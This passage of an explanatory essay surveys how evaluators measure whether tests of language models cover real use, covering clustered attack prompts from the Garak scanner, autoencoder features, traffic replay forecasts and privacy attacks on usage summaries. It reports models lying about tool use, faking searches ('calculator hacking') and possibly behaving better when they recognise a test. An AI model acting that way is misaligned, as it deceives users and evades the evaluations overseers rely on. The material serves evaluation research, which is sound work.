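Suppose an evaluator runs two attack prompts 25 times each. If both attacks always work, the weight is 1/51 for one shared cluster and 1/676 for two separate ones, so the results favour merging by a factor of about 13. If one attack always works and the other never does, the results favour separate clusters by a factor of nearly ten trillion. The method merges prompts in an order set by their embeddings and uses the test results to decide where to stop.

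The researchers took four sets of attacks from Garak, a program that scans language models for weaknesses. One set tries to make a model print control codes that can disrupt a computer terminal. Another asks it to repeat a word forever, to see whether it starts producing other data. A third hides an instruction in a translation task, and the fourth asks for JavaScript code that may call for software packages that don't exist. The researchers ran each prompt 25 times on Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B, two small open models with 2.8 billion parameters each. They fitted the Bayesian model to four fifths of the prompts and predicted how often the attack would work on the remaining fifth. They repeated this with a different fifth each time until they had a prediction for every prompt. The table gives the average error, apparently in percentage points.

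| Attack set (prompts) | Model | One overall rate | Embedding clusters | Word-frequency clusters | Hand-labelled clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal codes (58) | Mamba | 45.5 | 12.2 | 10.7 | 12.9 |
| | Pythia | 33.0 | 19.6 | 15.3 | 21.4 |
| Endless repetition (36) | Mamba | 22.0 | 13.8 | 20.7 | 9.5 |
| | Pythia | 17.9 | 12.8 | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| Hidden instruction (64) | Mamba | 22.5 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 18.9 |
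| | Pythia | 22.8 | 18.2 | 19.3 | 17.3 |
| JavaScript packages (64) | Mamba | 8.4 | 6.3 | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| | Pythia | 7.6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.9 |

Embedding clusters predicted better than the overall rate in all eight cases, reducing the error by 4 to 73 percent. The reduction was largest for the terminal codes on Mamba. Those attacks worked 31 percent of the time overall, but predicting that rate for every prompt gave an error of 45.5 points, so most prompts must have worked nearly always or nearly never. The results of similar prompts are very informative in such a case. Similar prompts added almost nothing to the prediction for the hidden instruction on Mamba.

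The word-frequency clusters use a much older technique that represents a text by how often it uses each word, giving less weight to common words. They did about as well as the embedding clusters, or better, in seven of the eight cases, so much of the gain probably comes from shared wording among variants of the same attack.

The researchers used hand-made labels to spread each kind of prompt over the five parts, so a held-out prompt usually had similar prompts in the other parts. That suits the premise, which concerns new prompts in regions that already have tests. But prompts in a region of real traffic vary much more than variants of an attack, and larger models may fail in less repetitive ways than these two.

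Llewellyn and colleagues also estimate that the usual methods, which treat every prompt as independent, overcount the independent tests by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. They count each cluster as one test, which matches the design effect only if the prompts within each cluster all pass or all fail. Their estimate also depends on the prior. For a set of 64 prompts, the expected number of clusters under the prior is between about 22 and 44, which implies an overcount of 1.5 to 2.9 times before any results are considered.

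The overall success rate in this model is the unweighted average over clusters, so a cluster of one prompt counts as much as a cluster of twenty. Weighting clusters equally lowered the estimate for terminal codes on Mamba from 31 to 26 percent. The lower figure describes how well the attack works across the kinds of prompt in the set. To estimate the failure rate in use, an evaluator would have to weight the clusters by traffic.

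The interval around the average for terminal codes on Mamba shrank from 22–40 percent to 24–28 percent, although fewer independent tests should make it wider. It is narrow because it reflects only uncertainty about the clusters in the set, and running each prompt 25 times makes that uncertainty small. It doesn't account for kinds of attack that the set lacks.

### Text compared with measured behaviour

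Ordinary questions are less repetitive than attack sets, and a study from October 2026 suggests that their text predicts a model's behaviour much less well. In *RA-MoWE*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) aimed to match each question with a suitable reasoning procedure, such as answering directly, comparing several attempts or revising a first draft. They used 600 training questions and 300 test questions from mathematics, science and programming benchmarks.

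To measure behaviour, the researchers ran every question through 12 procedures, three times each, and averaged the results to give each question 12 scores. They then used k-means to group the training questions into six clusters by these scores. Two geometry questions could fall in different clusters if one benefited from revision and the other from repeated attempts. Next, they trained a small network to predict the 12 scores from a text embedding, and assigned each test question to the cluster nearest its predicted scores. This had an advantage over ordinary text clustering because the network had learned from measured behaviour which aspects of the text matter.

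The predicted cluster matched the measured one for 37.7 percent of the test questions with GPT-4o-mini and for 12.0 percent with Claude Haiku 4.5. Random guessing among six clusters would match about 17 percent. With Haiku, the network put 277 of the 300 questions in the same cluster. A closely related clustering put 301 of the 600 training questions in one cluster, so always choosing the largest cluster might match about half of the test questions, more than the network matched with GPT-4o-mini.

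Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the measured clusters. By the researchers' formula, three runs determine a question's 12 scores only to within 1.01, with 95 percent confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula covers the worst case. The researchers also checked repeatability directly by choosing the best procedure for each question from two runs and scoring it on the third. GPT-4o-mini averaged 40.6 percent this way, compared with 34.8 percent for the single procedure that had done best in training. For Haiku, the gain was 3.4 points or almost nothing, depending on how they broke ties. Haiku's clusters may therefore have been hard to predict partly because they weren't very stable.

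Cheng and colleagues also used each grouping to build or choose a specialised procedure for every cluster, and scored the procedures on new questions. The last column shows the results of a separate test on repairing real software.

| Grouping | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini, software repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured behaviour | 61.0% | 27.4% | 24.5% |
| Behaviour predicted from text | 52.1% | 29.2% | 20.0% |
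| Text embedding (BGE) | 53.0% | 29.4% | 18.0% |
| Text embedding (Qwen3) | 58.6% | 30.5% | – |
| Random groups | 52.3% | 27.7% | 18.0% |
| No groups | 53.8% | 27.2% | 17.5% |

Groups based on the BGE embedding did about as well as random groups with Haiku and on software repair. The Qwen3 groups scored higher, so the choice of embedding matters. Grouping by measured behaviour clearly scored best in two of the three columns, but the comparison favours it, because the researchers had to run each test question 36 times, across all 12 procedures, before assigning it to a cluster. For Haiku that costs about $0.40 a question, and an evaluator who already has those runs hardly needs a region to predict the result.

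The study concerns which procedure helps with a question, while a coverage claim concerns whether the model fails. The study still gives reason not to assume that an embedding captures what a prompt demands of a model. The attack sets probably gave better results because their clusters contained near-copies. A region that covers all questions about drug doses is unlikely to be that uniform.

Regions based on past behaviour can also miss differences that no one has measured. Cheng and colleagues prove that two questions can have identical scores under every procedure in the panel and still differ in which of two new procedures is the right choice.

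### Grouping a model's errors

Researchers in computer vision faced the same problem before chat models were common. An image classifier may do well on average but fail on a subgroup that nobody has labelled, such as cars photographed at night. Slice discovery is the search for such subgroups among a model's errors.

Domino, a method that Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues published in 2022, embeds images in a space shared with text. It looks for groups of images that lie close together and have the same correct label and similar predictions. It can therefore separate street scenes that the classifier gets right from similar scenes that it gets wrong. Because text is in the same space, the method can also look for a phrase that describes each group. In 2023, Fulton Wang and colleagues instead used embeddings based on influence. Their method estimates how each training example affects the model's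 loss on each test example, and groups test examples that the same training data affect in similar ways. The groups can help identify training data that cause the errors.

Influence might connect the three questions with the misplaced decimal point, even though their texts have little in common. But calculating it requires the model's parameters and, to trace the cause, its training data, which outside evaluators of commercial models don't have. Both methods also start from test cases with known answers, so they can organise failures the evaluator has already seen but can't reveal failures in areas without tests. The clusters Saban built for FailureScope, based mainly on which models failed each task, have the same limitation.

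### Features inside the model

A language model's internal state is available for every prompt, whether or not anyone has marked the answer. As the model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list x as a sum of directions d_j, chosen from a large fixed collection:

x ≈ Σ z_j d_j

Training keeps most of the strengths z_j at zero, so only a few directions are active at once. Researchers treat each direction as a feature and have a language model describe the texts that activate it. A feature might respond to football, legal language or a user's mistaken assumption. A feature for mistaken assumptions could separate the question about the pharmacist's advice from the other two questions about paracetamol, even if an ordinary embedding puts all three in the same region.

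Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, use such features to look for gaps in test sets. Their method, Competency Gaps, first averages the activation of feature c over the tokens of prompt i, which gives s(c, i). The coverage of the feature in a benchmark is its total activation divided by the average total of all K features:

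χ(c) = Σ_i s(c, i) / [ (1/K) Σ_c′ Σ_i s(c′, i) ]

If four features have total activations of 6, 1, 1 and 0 in a benchmark, the average is 2, so their coverage is 3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. To score the model on a feature, the researchers average its results on the prompts, weighted by the feature's activation on each prompt, s(c, i). If a feature has an activation of 0.8 on a question the model gets wrong and 0.2 on one it gets right, the score is 0.2.

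They applied the method to ten benchmarks of facts, mathematics, reasoning, ethics and bias, using a sparse autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B. Coverage was very uneven, and 314 features, about 1 percent, were missing from all ten benchmarks. These included features labeled "The assistant explaining why it needs more information" and "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements". In a separate analysis, compilation and computer security were among the least covered concepts in SWE-Bench, which tests software repair. This gap is easy to confirm because none of the benchmark's twelve projects is a compiler or a security tool.

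Unlike in the coverage of regions, a prompt here counts towards every feature it activates, so a question about warfarin can count as medicine, negation and a request for a list at once. The figure is also relative, so a benchmark with ten copies of every question has the same coverage as the original, and so does one with a tenth of the questions in the same proportions. A coverage of 1 therefore doesn't show that a feature has enough tests.

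Averaging over tokens can hide the features that matter most in a hard case. If a negation feature has a strength of 5 on the word "not" and 0 elsewhere, its average is 0.5 in a ten-token question but only 0.01 in a 500-token prompt, so a crucial "not" in a long prompt would hardly affect the average.

Bohacek and colleagues dropped a random fifth of the questions 100 times and found that the scores barely changed. They also removed 100 questions strongly linked to the model's best features, which lowered its median score by 0.6 percent on average. Removing 100 linked to its worst features raised the score by 1.3 percent. The formula nearly guarantees these shifts, because the scores are weighted averages of the results on those same questions. They do not report testing whether a feature's score predicts results on new prompts, so the evidence for uniform behaviour is weaker here than for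 the attack clusters. They also note that a feature may score badly only because it is active on difficult questions.

The method can find gaps only among the features the autoencoder has learned. When the researchers replaced the Llama autoencoder with one for a smaller Gemma model, the main themes reappeared but the individual features didn't match one to one, so the count of 314 applies only to one particular collection of features. Labels can also mislead. One of Llama's worst features was labeled "Image contrast adjustments in photo editing and computer vision", although the model handles only text. The researchers found that image metadata, editing scripts and tutorials activated the feature.

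### Autoencoders compared with random baselines

The argument for using features instead of a separate embedding model is that features reflect what the tested model itself represents. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on the usual evidence for this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained ordinary autoencoders and three versions with partly random components. One kept its random directions throughout training, another let its directions move only slightly from their random starting points, and the third fixed at random which activations trigger each feature. If the usual quality scores depend on learning the model's real features, these versions should score much worse.

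| Measure | Best-known use | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Describing what activates a feature | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | Detecting known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | Changing specific facts in the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Labels for features built on random components scored almost as well for fit, so a readable label is poor evidence that a feature is one of the model's own concepts.

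In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. All four autoencoder designs they tested reproduced about 71 percent of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features and the fourth recovered 43 percent. The recovered features were almost exclusively the most common ones. If autoencoders trained on a real model's activations behave the same way, a test set could activate every feature an autoencoder has learned and still contain none of the rare concepts. A list of regions made with Clio can also miss rare concepts, because Clio sets a minimum cluster size.

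Despite these results, a list of missing features is still useful. An evaluator can read it, as with SWE-Bench, and check by hand whether the benchmark really lacks those subjects. But the percentage of active features is a weak measure of how much of the model's behaviour the tests have reached.

### Neuron coverage and the search for failures

Software engineers have tried to measure coverage inside neural networks since 2017, when a tool called DeepXplore introduced neuron coverage. This is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold on at least one test, much as code coverage is the share of a program's code that tests execute. Later versions divide each neuron's usual activation range into sections, or count values outside that range. Researchers hoped that tests with higher coverage would expose more faults.

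In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) examined seven such measures on language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama 2. For the classification tests, they took 5,000 texts that a model handled correctly and made two slightly altered versions of each, one that left the model's answer the same and one that made it wrong. In one example, the model had to decide whether two questions were equivalent. Misspelling "How" as "Htow" made no difference, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" reversed the answer. A single letter can thus reverse an answer, as "not" does in the warfarin example, although here the correct answer stays the same.

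Adding the altered texts raised neuron coverage, but the harmful changes raised it by only 0.32 percent more than the harmless ones. Nearly all of the increase came from the texts being new, whether or not the model failed on them. Using coverage to guide test generation produced 4.56 percent more failures according to the abstract and 3.35 percent more according to the introduction.

Coverage worked better as a measure of diversity. In 26 of 33 configurations, it ranked a varied set of texts above two sets made of variations on a few originals. In 30 of 33, it distinguished sets with more balanced categories from those with less balanced ones. Ren and colleagues recommend it for checking diversity but not for judging how well a test set reveals errors. Choosing a threshold poses the same difficulty as choosing the size of regions. At a threshold of 0.25, the original texts already activated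 every neuron in BERT, so a better test set could not score higher.

Internal states are more useful when the evaluator also has some marked answers. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clotho*, rank inputs by how likely a model is to fail on them, before it has produced any output. Their method takes the model's internal state at the last token of the input, from a layer about two thirds of the way through. It then fits a Gaussian mixture model to the states of inputs that the model is known to handle correctly. If p(h) is the density of that mixture at the state h of a new input, the input's score is:

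Surprise = −log p(h)

An input with a high score is unlike those the model handles well, so it is tested first. The method starts with about ten inputs and chooses more for people to mark. Half of these additions lie between existing groups of good inputs, and the other half far from anything already marked.

The researchers tried this on eight tasks, such as correcting spelling, repairing data files and finding errors in Python code. After people marked 500 inputs per task, on average 5.4 percent of the total, the method ranked a random failing input above a random passing one 71.6 percent of the time. Random guessing would score 50 percent, and a simpler method that assumes a single group of good inputs scored 65.5 percent. The rankings also carried over from small open models to commercial ones. GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite failed an average of 42.5 of the first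 100 inputs in the queue, compared with 18.7 when the inputs were in random order.

This is the best evidence so far that closeness in a model's internal representations helps predict failures on new inputs. But none of the baselines Yoon and colleagues describe uses an ordinary text embedding, so the study doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from using the model's internal representations. The share of correct rankings also varied widely across tasks and models, from 57 to 91 percent.

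The signal also depends on the task. For spelling, a measure of the separation between passing and failing inputs fell from 0.736 to 0.314 when the researchers used a space fitted to another task's good inputs. All eight tasks use a fixed instruction with one part that changes, and the researchers say the method isn't meant for open-ended conversation. To use the method on a chat model, an evaluator would first need to divide the traffic into tasks and then mark inputs in each.

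A clean division into tasks can reveal little about individual prompts. In the same data, the eight tasks form very distinct clusters inside Llama 3.1 8B, and the model's success rate ranges from 34 percent of inputs when finding Python errors to 80 percent when correcting spelling. But if the tasks had equal weight, G would be about 10 percent, meaning that knowing the task would remove only a tenth of the error in predicting whether the model passes a given input. G would be this low because most tasks contain many inputs that the model passes and many that it fails.

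An evaluator can use such a ranking to look for weaknesses but still needs a separate random sample to measure how common they are.

Regions built from a model's states or errors may also need rebuilding when the model changes. A new version can handle "not" correctly but have a new fault, so groups that were uniform for the old version may be mixed for the new one. Regions based on text keep the same borders for every model, so evaluators can use them to compare versions, but they have to recheck how uniform each model's results are within each region. They can do this without access to the model's internal states by splitting each region's tests in half at random and predicting the results of one half from the other.

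## Whether recorded traffic stands for future use

Even if an evaluator has a stable map, knows that the model behaves much the same throughout each region, and has run many tests in every region, the results describe only the traffic in the log used to build the map. That log records what people typed to an earlier model, whose rules and tools limited what they could do with it. The coverage claim is about a different model, and its users may want other things from it.

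### How a model changes its own traffic

A release can change the proportions of traffic while the kinds of request stay the same. It can also change the task that the same wording requests, as when the pharmacy in the earlier example connected its ordering system. A new ability brings in prompts that people had no reason to send before, such as a photograph of a pill packet with the question "Can I take two of these?" once the model can read images. A log probably also contains too few of the requests that the old model refused or handled badly, because people stop making them.

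The mix of tasks in recorded traffic can change quickly. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. Over that period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent. The share spent operating software, which includes deploying and monitoring it, rose from 14 to 21 percent, and writing and data analysis together roughly doubled to about 20 percent. A test set that matched October's traffic would have given bug fixing 1.7 times the weight it had in April's traffic.

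Ordinary chat traffic also changed, partly for reasons unrelated to the model. In its March Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) compared a week of Claude.ai conversations from February with a sample from November 2025. Coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on winter break. Personal use rose from 35 to 42 percent as more casual users signed up. Some of the coding moved to the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own products.

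A shift of this size may barely change the overall failure rate. If 7 percent of conversations move from coursework to personal use, the overall rate changes by 0.07 times the difference between the two failure rates. With failure rates of 1 and 5 percent, the change is 0.28 percentage points. Almost all the work tasks in the February sample had also appeared in earlier samples, so an evaluator could have corrected for much of the change by reweighting old results. However, Anthropic takes its tasks from O*NET, a catalogue of what people do in American occupations, and a new way of using a model can easily fall under an old task.

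The model also affects traffic within a single conversation. Let U describe how users write and M how the model answers. The probability of a first prompt u₁, an answer a₁ and a second prompt u₂ is:

P(u₁, a₁, u₂) = U(u₁) M(a₁ | u₁) U(u₂ | u₁, a₁)

A new model changes M, and with it the frequency of each second prompt, even if users' habits stay the same. Suppose the old model answered questions about paracetamol by asking whether the user had been drinking. The log then contains second prompts such as "yes, six beers", which give a new model the information it needs to warn about liver damage. If the new model never asks about alcohol, it will rarely receive such prompts after release, so tests drawn from the log would make it look safer than it is.

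### Company logs and public collections

Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to compare WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M with Claude.ai. Coding made up 15 to 25 percent of conversations in all three, but the other common uses differed. WildChat had many requests for image generator prompts, and LMSYS-Chat-1M had more conversations in which users tested what a model could and would do. On Claude.ai, writing, research and education each made up 6 to 10 percent of conversations.

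These differences caused problems in Anthropic's 2026 pilot with outside research groups. The researchers wrote questions for Claude to answer about every conversation and tested them first on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check the answers. But WildChat leans towards casual and creative use, and Anthropic found that some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude traffic. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), staff withheld all the results of one question in the Oxford study because they strongly suspected that its wording had distorted them. An evaluator who tunes a clustering procedure on public chats and then applies it to a company's traffic runs the same risk.

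Company logs also have gaps. The original Clio study and the pilot both left out Team, Enterprise and API customers, which removes most business use. In February 2026, the ten most common tasks made up 33 percent of API traffic but only 19 percent of Claude.ai conversations. The shares of API traffic from automated sales outreach and automated trading had each at least doubled in three months. Such uses would have little weight in a map of consumer chats, although software may act on the answers before any person reads them.

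### Questions written by a language model

A product without users has no recorded traffic, so developers often have a language model write test questions from the product's documents. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, compared 1,851 such questions with 322 that students at Warsaw University of Technology said they had recently needed answered. Both sets were for a chatbot that helps students of one faculty with timetables, scholarships and procedures.

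| | Written by a model | From students |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Questions about class schedules | 8.3% | 27.0% |
| Questions answered by the three most used documents | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| Questions that no single document answers | 0% | 49% |
| Correct document among the first five results | 82–90% | 53–55% |

The last row gives the range over three retrieval systems. That row and the row on the most used documents exclude the students' questions that no single document answers.

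The researchers sorted the generated questions and the students' questions into 18 categories drawn from the students' questions. The generated questions covered all but one, the academic calendar, which held 7.5 percent of the students' questions, so traffic coverage by category was 92.5 percent. Yet retrieval did worse on the students' questions than on the generated ones in six of the seven largest categories that the sets share. The generated questions covered the right topics but were not worded the way students write. For example, a generated question might be "What administrative conditions must a student meet to register for the next semester?", where a student types "Timetable?".

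Even the scores of 53 to 55 percent overstate how well the three systems work. The students' questions concentrate on so few pages that a program returning the same five popular pages every time would score 54.5 percent, as much as the best of the three. Choosing a system by its score on the generated questions would also have been a mistake, because the slowest system came first on them but did no better than the others on the students' questions and took eight times as long as the fastest.

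Generating more questions would not have helped, because random samples of 165 generated questions already had nearly the same mix of categories as the full set. Further questions mainly reached more documents. Kucia and Gawlik still recommend generated questions to check that a system can find everything in its collection, and real ones to check that it handles short and vague requests. Their real questions are a rough substitute for traffic, since 89 students recalled them in a survey before the chatbot had any users. The study also covers only one faculty and one question generator with its default settings.

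A model may also recognise that a test is artificial. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 conversations to separate copies of the same model and asked whether each conversation came from real use or from an evaluation. The copies labelled 5.4 percent of the real conversations as evaluations, compared with 98.9 to 100 percent of the conversations in each group of conventional evaluations. Most of the conventional evaluations were recognisable from obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, artificial prompts written to fill an empty region will make that region look safer than it is.

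### Replaying past conversations

Williams and colleagues avoid artificial prompts by using the log directly, a method they call deployment simulation. They draw past user messages at random and keep each conversation up to that message. The candidate model then writes the next answer. Automated graders check the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share showing each kind is the forecast of its rate once the model is in use. After release, the same graders examine real conversations to check the forecast.

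The study drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, Enterprise and API traffic, and the programming agent Codex. For technical reasons, it also left out every conversation with an attached file, so the photograph of the pill packet would be missing from this log too.

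As a baseline, the researchers used Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of one kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them (92 percent), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54 percent). Three of the baseline's six misses involved extremist content, which Challenging Prompts did not elicit from any of the models, so it predicted no change. Without those three cases, replay was right in nine of ten and Challenging Prompts in seven of ten, so replay's lead is modest and based on few cases.

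The team also publicly registered numerical forecasts for GPT-5.4. It filed the first set on 6 March 2026, before the release, and replaced it on 20 April with forecasts from an improved procedure. The final forecasts came after the release, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. The table shows five of the 20 forecasts, as rates per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
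|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Replay's forecast of the rate was 21 times too low, and repeating the GPT-5.2 rate would have been closer. Over all 20 behaviours, replay also failed the main registered test, which was to beat the assumption that nothing would change. It scored better than that assumption on 11 behaviours but not on average. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay came closer on eight, but nobody knows before a release which behaviours will change that much.

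To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own traffic. Any gap between the rates in that replay and the real rates must come from the simulation, such as from tools that worked differently. The gap between that replay and GPT-5.4's replay of GPT-5.2's traffic shows the effect of the changed prompts. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

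This is the most direct evidence so far on whether old traffic can represent new traffic, and it is fairly encouraging. Old prompts gave usable estimates from one release to the next within one product. Replaying only one answer at a time also seems to have done little harm, since simulating several turns brought no clear improvement in preliminary experiments. But the models belong to one series and have similar abilities, and Williams and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do. They also found that the rate of a behaviour often varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models. Changes to the models' standing instructions explain an unknown part of that variation. The researchers suspect that the most recent traffic would have worked better than the longer period they used.

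Public chats are less accurate than recent ChatGPT traffic for forecasting rates in future use, but they are still informative. Error is the larger of the forecast and true rates divided by the smaller, so a forecast of half or twice the true rate has an error of 2. The average error was 1.75 with recent ChatGPT traffic and 2.44 with 100,000 public WildChat conversations for each model. Forecasts from WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

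Replaying recorded traffic reveals little about rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit for these experiments at one in 200,000 messages. The search for new kinds of misbehaviour was less sensitive. After the release of GPT-5.4, it could rule out only kinds that occur more often than about once in 35,000 answers, and only if the search detects every kind that appears at least ten times. The checks compare the graders' verdicts before and after release, so they cannot reveal a failure that the graders miss both times.

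### What regions add to replay

These results weaken the case for clustering, because a developer with a traffic log can estimate how often common failures occur by replaying a random sample, without dividing the embedding space into regions.

However, the developer can't tell from a single rate where the failures are. A map can help locate them. A replay of 100,000 messages might produce 36 harassing answers, close to the forecast for GPT-5.4. Suppose the map has 1,000 equally busy regions and the failures fall among them at random. The chance that at least one region contains three or more failures is then below 1 percent. A region with three therefore deserves a closer look, unless all three come from one user.

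An evaluator can also use regions to find what a log lacks, given another set of prompts to compare it with. Suppose a company plans to sell its model to hospitals and asks nurses to write 500 prompts. Prompts that fall in regions with hardly any traffic, or far from every centre, show which parts of the planned use the log barely covers. The comparison can't reveal a kind of prompt that neither the nurses nor the past users wrote.

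After release, evaluators can use a frozen map to direct new tests to regions whose share of traffic grows. Tamkin and colleagues describe how Anthropic similarly uses Clio to monitor for unforeseen problems when it launches new capabilities. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) instead starts from how users respond and uses reasoning models to work out what went wrong. For rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest combining replay with a form of importance sampling that favours conversations in which misbehaviour is likely. Regions with earlier failures would be an obvious place to look for such conversations.

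### Users who look for weak points

Traffic weights make sense for ordinary users, who choose their prompts without regard to whether the model will fail. The relevant figure for them is the weighted sum Σ w_k λ_k. Attackers choose prompts they expect to make the model fail, so an attacker who can find the weakest region faces something closer to the largest λ_k, however small that region's share of traffic has been.

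Suppose a model fails on half the prompts in a region with 0.01 percent of the traffic. The region adds only 0.005 percentage points to the overall failure rate. But an attacker who knows about the region has a 97 percent chance of at least one success in five independent attempts, and can tell others how to do the same. The region's share of traffic then grows because the model fails there.

Records of past attacks mostly show where earlier models were weak. When a developer fixes one weakness, attackers look for another, so the most frequent methods in the log may be the ones that no longer work. Attackers also adapt each message to the model's last answer, but a replayed conversation contains the old model's refusals. A new model might have complied two messages earlier, or refused in a way that led the attacker to try something else.

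Old attacks are still worth running, since a new model should at least withstand what people have already tried, but how often an attack occurred in the past shouldn't determine its weight. An evaluator can report the results of adversarial testing separately, along with the testers' skill, time and access. OpenAI likewise presents its simulation as a complement to adversarial testing.

Published clusters are also an incomplete guide to attacks. In its pilot, Anthropic shared most of the categories that described misuse, but altered or removed those that described how users got around its safeguards, which made up less than 5 percent of the categories in each study. This was reasonable, but it leaves outsiders with the least information about the categories that matter most for attacks.

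Anyone who bases a coverage claim on recorded traffic should state which product, users and months the log covers, and what the company filtered out. The claim should apply only to ordinary use and lapse when the product gains a tool or a group of users that the log doesn't contain.

### Who can check the claim

The people with the best evidence for a coverage claim usually have a stake in whether it is true. In a companion post to the simulation study, OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see real conversations, because labs have to keep them private. Outsiders often can't see a model's reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from their graders in the WildChat test, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1, although chance could explain the difference.

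Anthropic's pilot gave outsiders more than that, but still only categories and counts. An evaluator can see from these that a region is large, but without the conversations can't check whether it mixes questions that need opposite answers, or cluster the traffic again to see whether the region reappears. Anthropic could object to the outsiders' findings only on limited grounds, such as users' privacy or research accuracy. The company found the pilot slow and costly, and has not decided how far to expand it.

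Cluster summaries can reveal private details from the conversations they describe. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and other unique strings in 3,000 artificial conversations, clustered them and published a summary of each cluster. When the summaries quoted example conversations, planted strings appeared in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and deleted anything that looked like an identifier, and no planted string appeared in the summaries. This is a weak test of the defence, because the filter included patterns for the planted strings. The defence also cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. The missing clusters held only about 7 percent of the planted strings, so they were presumably small and their removal hid little of the traffic from outsiders.

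Summaries can leak private information even when they avoid quotations. In *CLIOPATRA*, researchers attacked a local copy of Clio by adding their own conversations to the data. An attacker who already knew a person's age, gender and one symptom could learn the person's illness from the published summaries in up to 65 percent of cases. An automated privacy check missed major leaks. The targets were artificial medical conversations, and the attack succeeded less often as the amount of other traffic grew.

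Anthropic considers such an attack on its real service impractical because it announces the sampling period only after a study, the planted conversations would have to survive random sampling from a very large volume of traffic, and staff review the results before release. It also commissioned an audit by a group at Imperial College London, which spent two weeks on the pilot's data and linked one cluster to a popular open-source project but identified no users. *CLIOPATRA* replies that people close to an outside study could know its design in advance, and that the audit did not consider this. The audit can't settle the dispute because the auditors worked from published results and planted no conversations.

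Companies can reduce the risk by keeping quotations out of summaries, removing identifying details, reviewing the output by hand and requiring more users per cluster. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum substantially, which will remove more of the rare uses from the map. A formal defence, differential privacy, has the same cost. *Urania* and *SHIP* (2026) both produce summaries under it. In its simplest form, for any two logs D and D′ that differ in one conversation, and any set S of possible publications, it requires:

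P(publication from D is in S) ≤ e^ε P(publication from D′ is in S)

With a small ε, neither a single conversation nor a handful can noticeably change what the company publishes. If ε = 0.1, five conversations can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. The summaries therefore can't reliably reveal a use that occurs only five times, whether someone is discussing an illness or making a dangerous request that the tests have missed.

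Some checks don't require publishing regions. An outside evaluator could submit test prompts and have the company compute, under an auditor's supervision, what share of current traffic they cover. A developer could also register its forecasts before release, as OpenAI first did for GPT-5.4, and let the auditor run the graders on real traffic afterwards. The auditor would see the conversations, or at least the code that processes them, while the public would see only the forecasts and outcomes.
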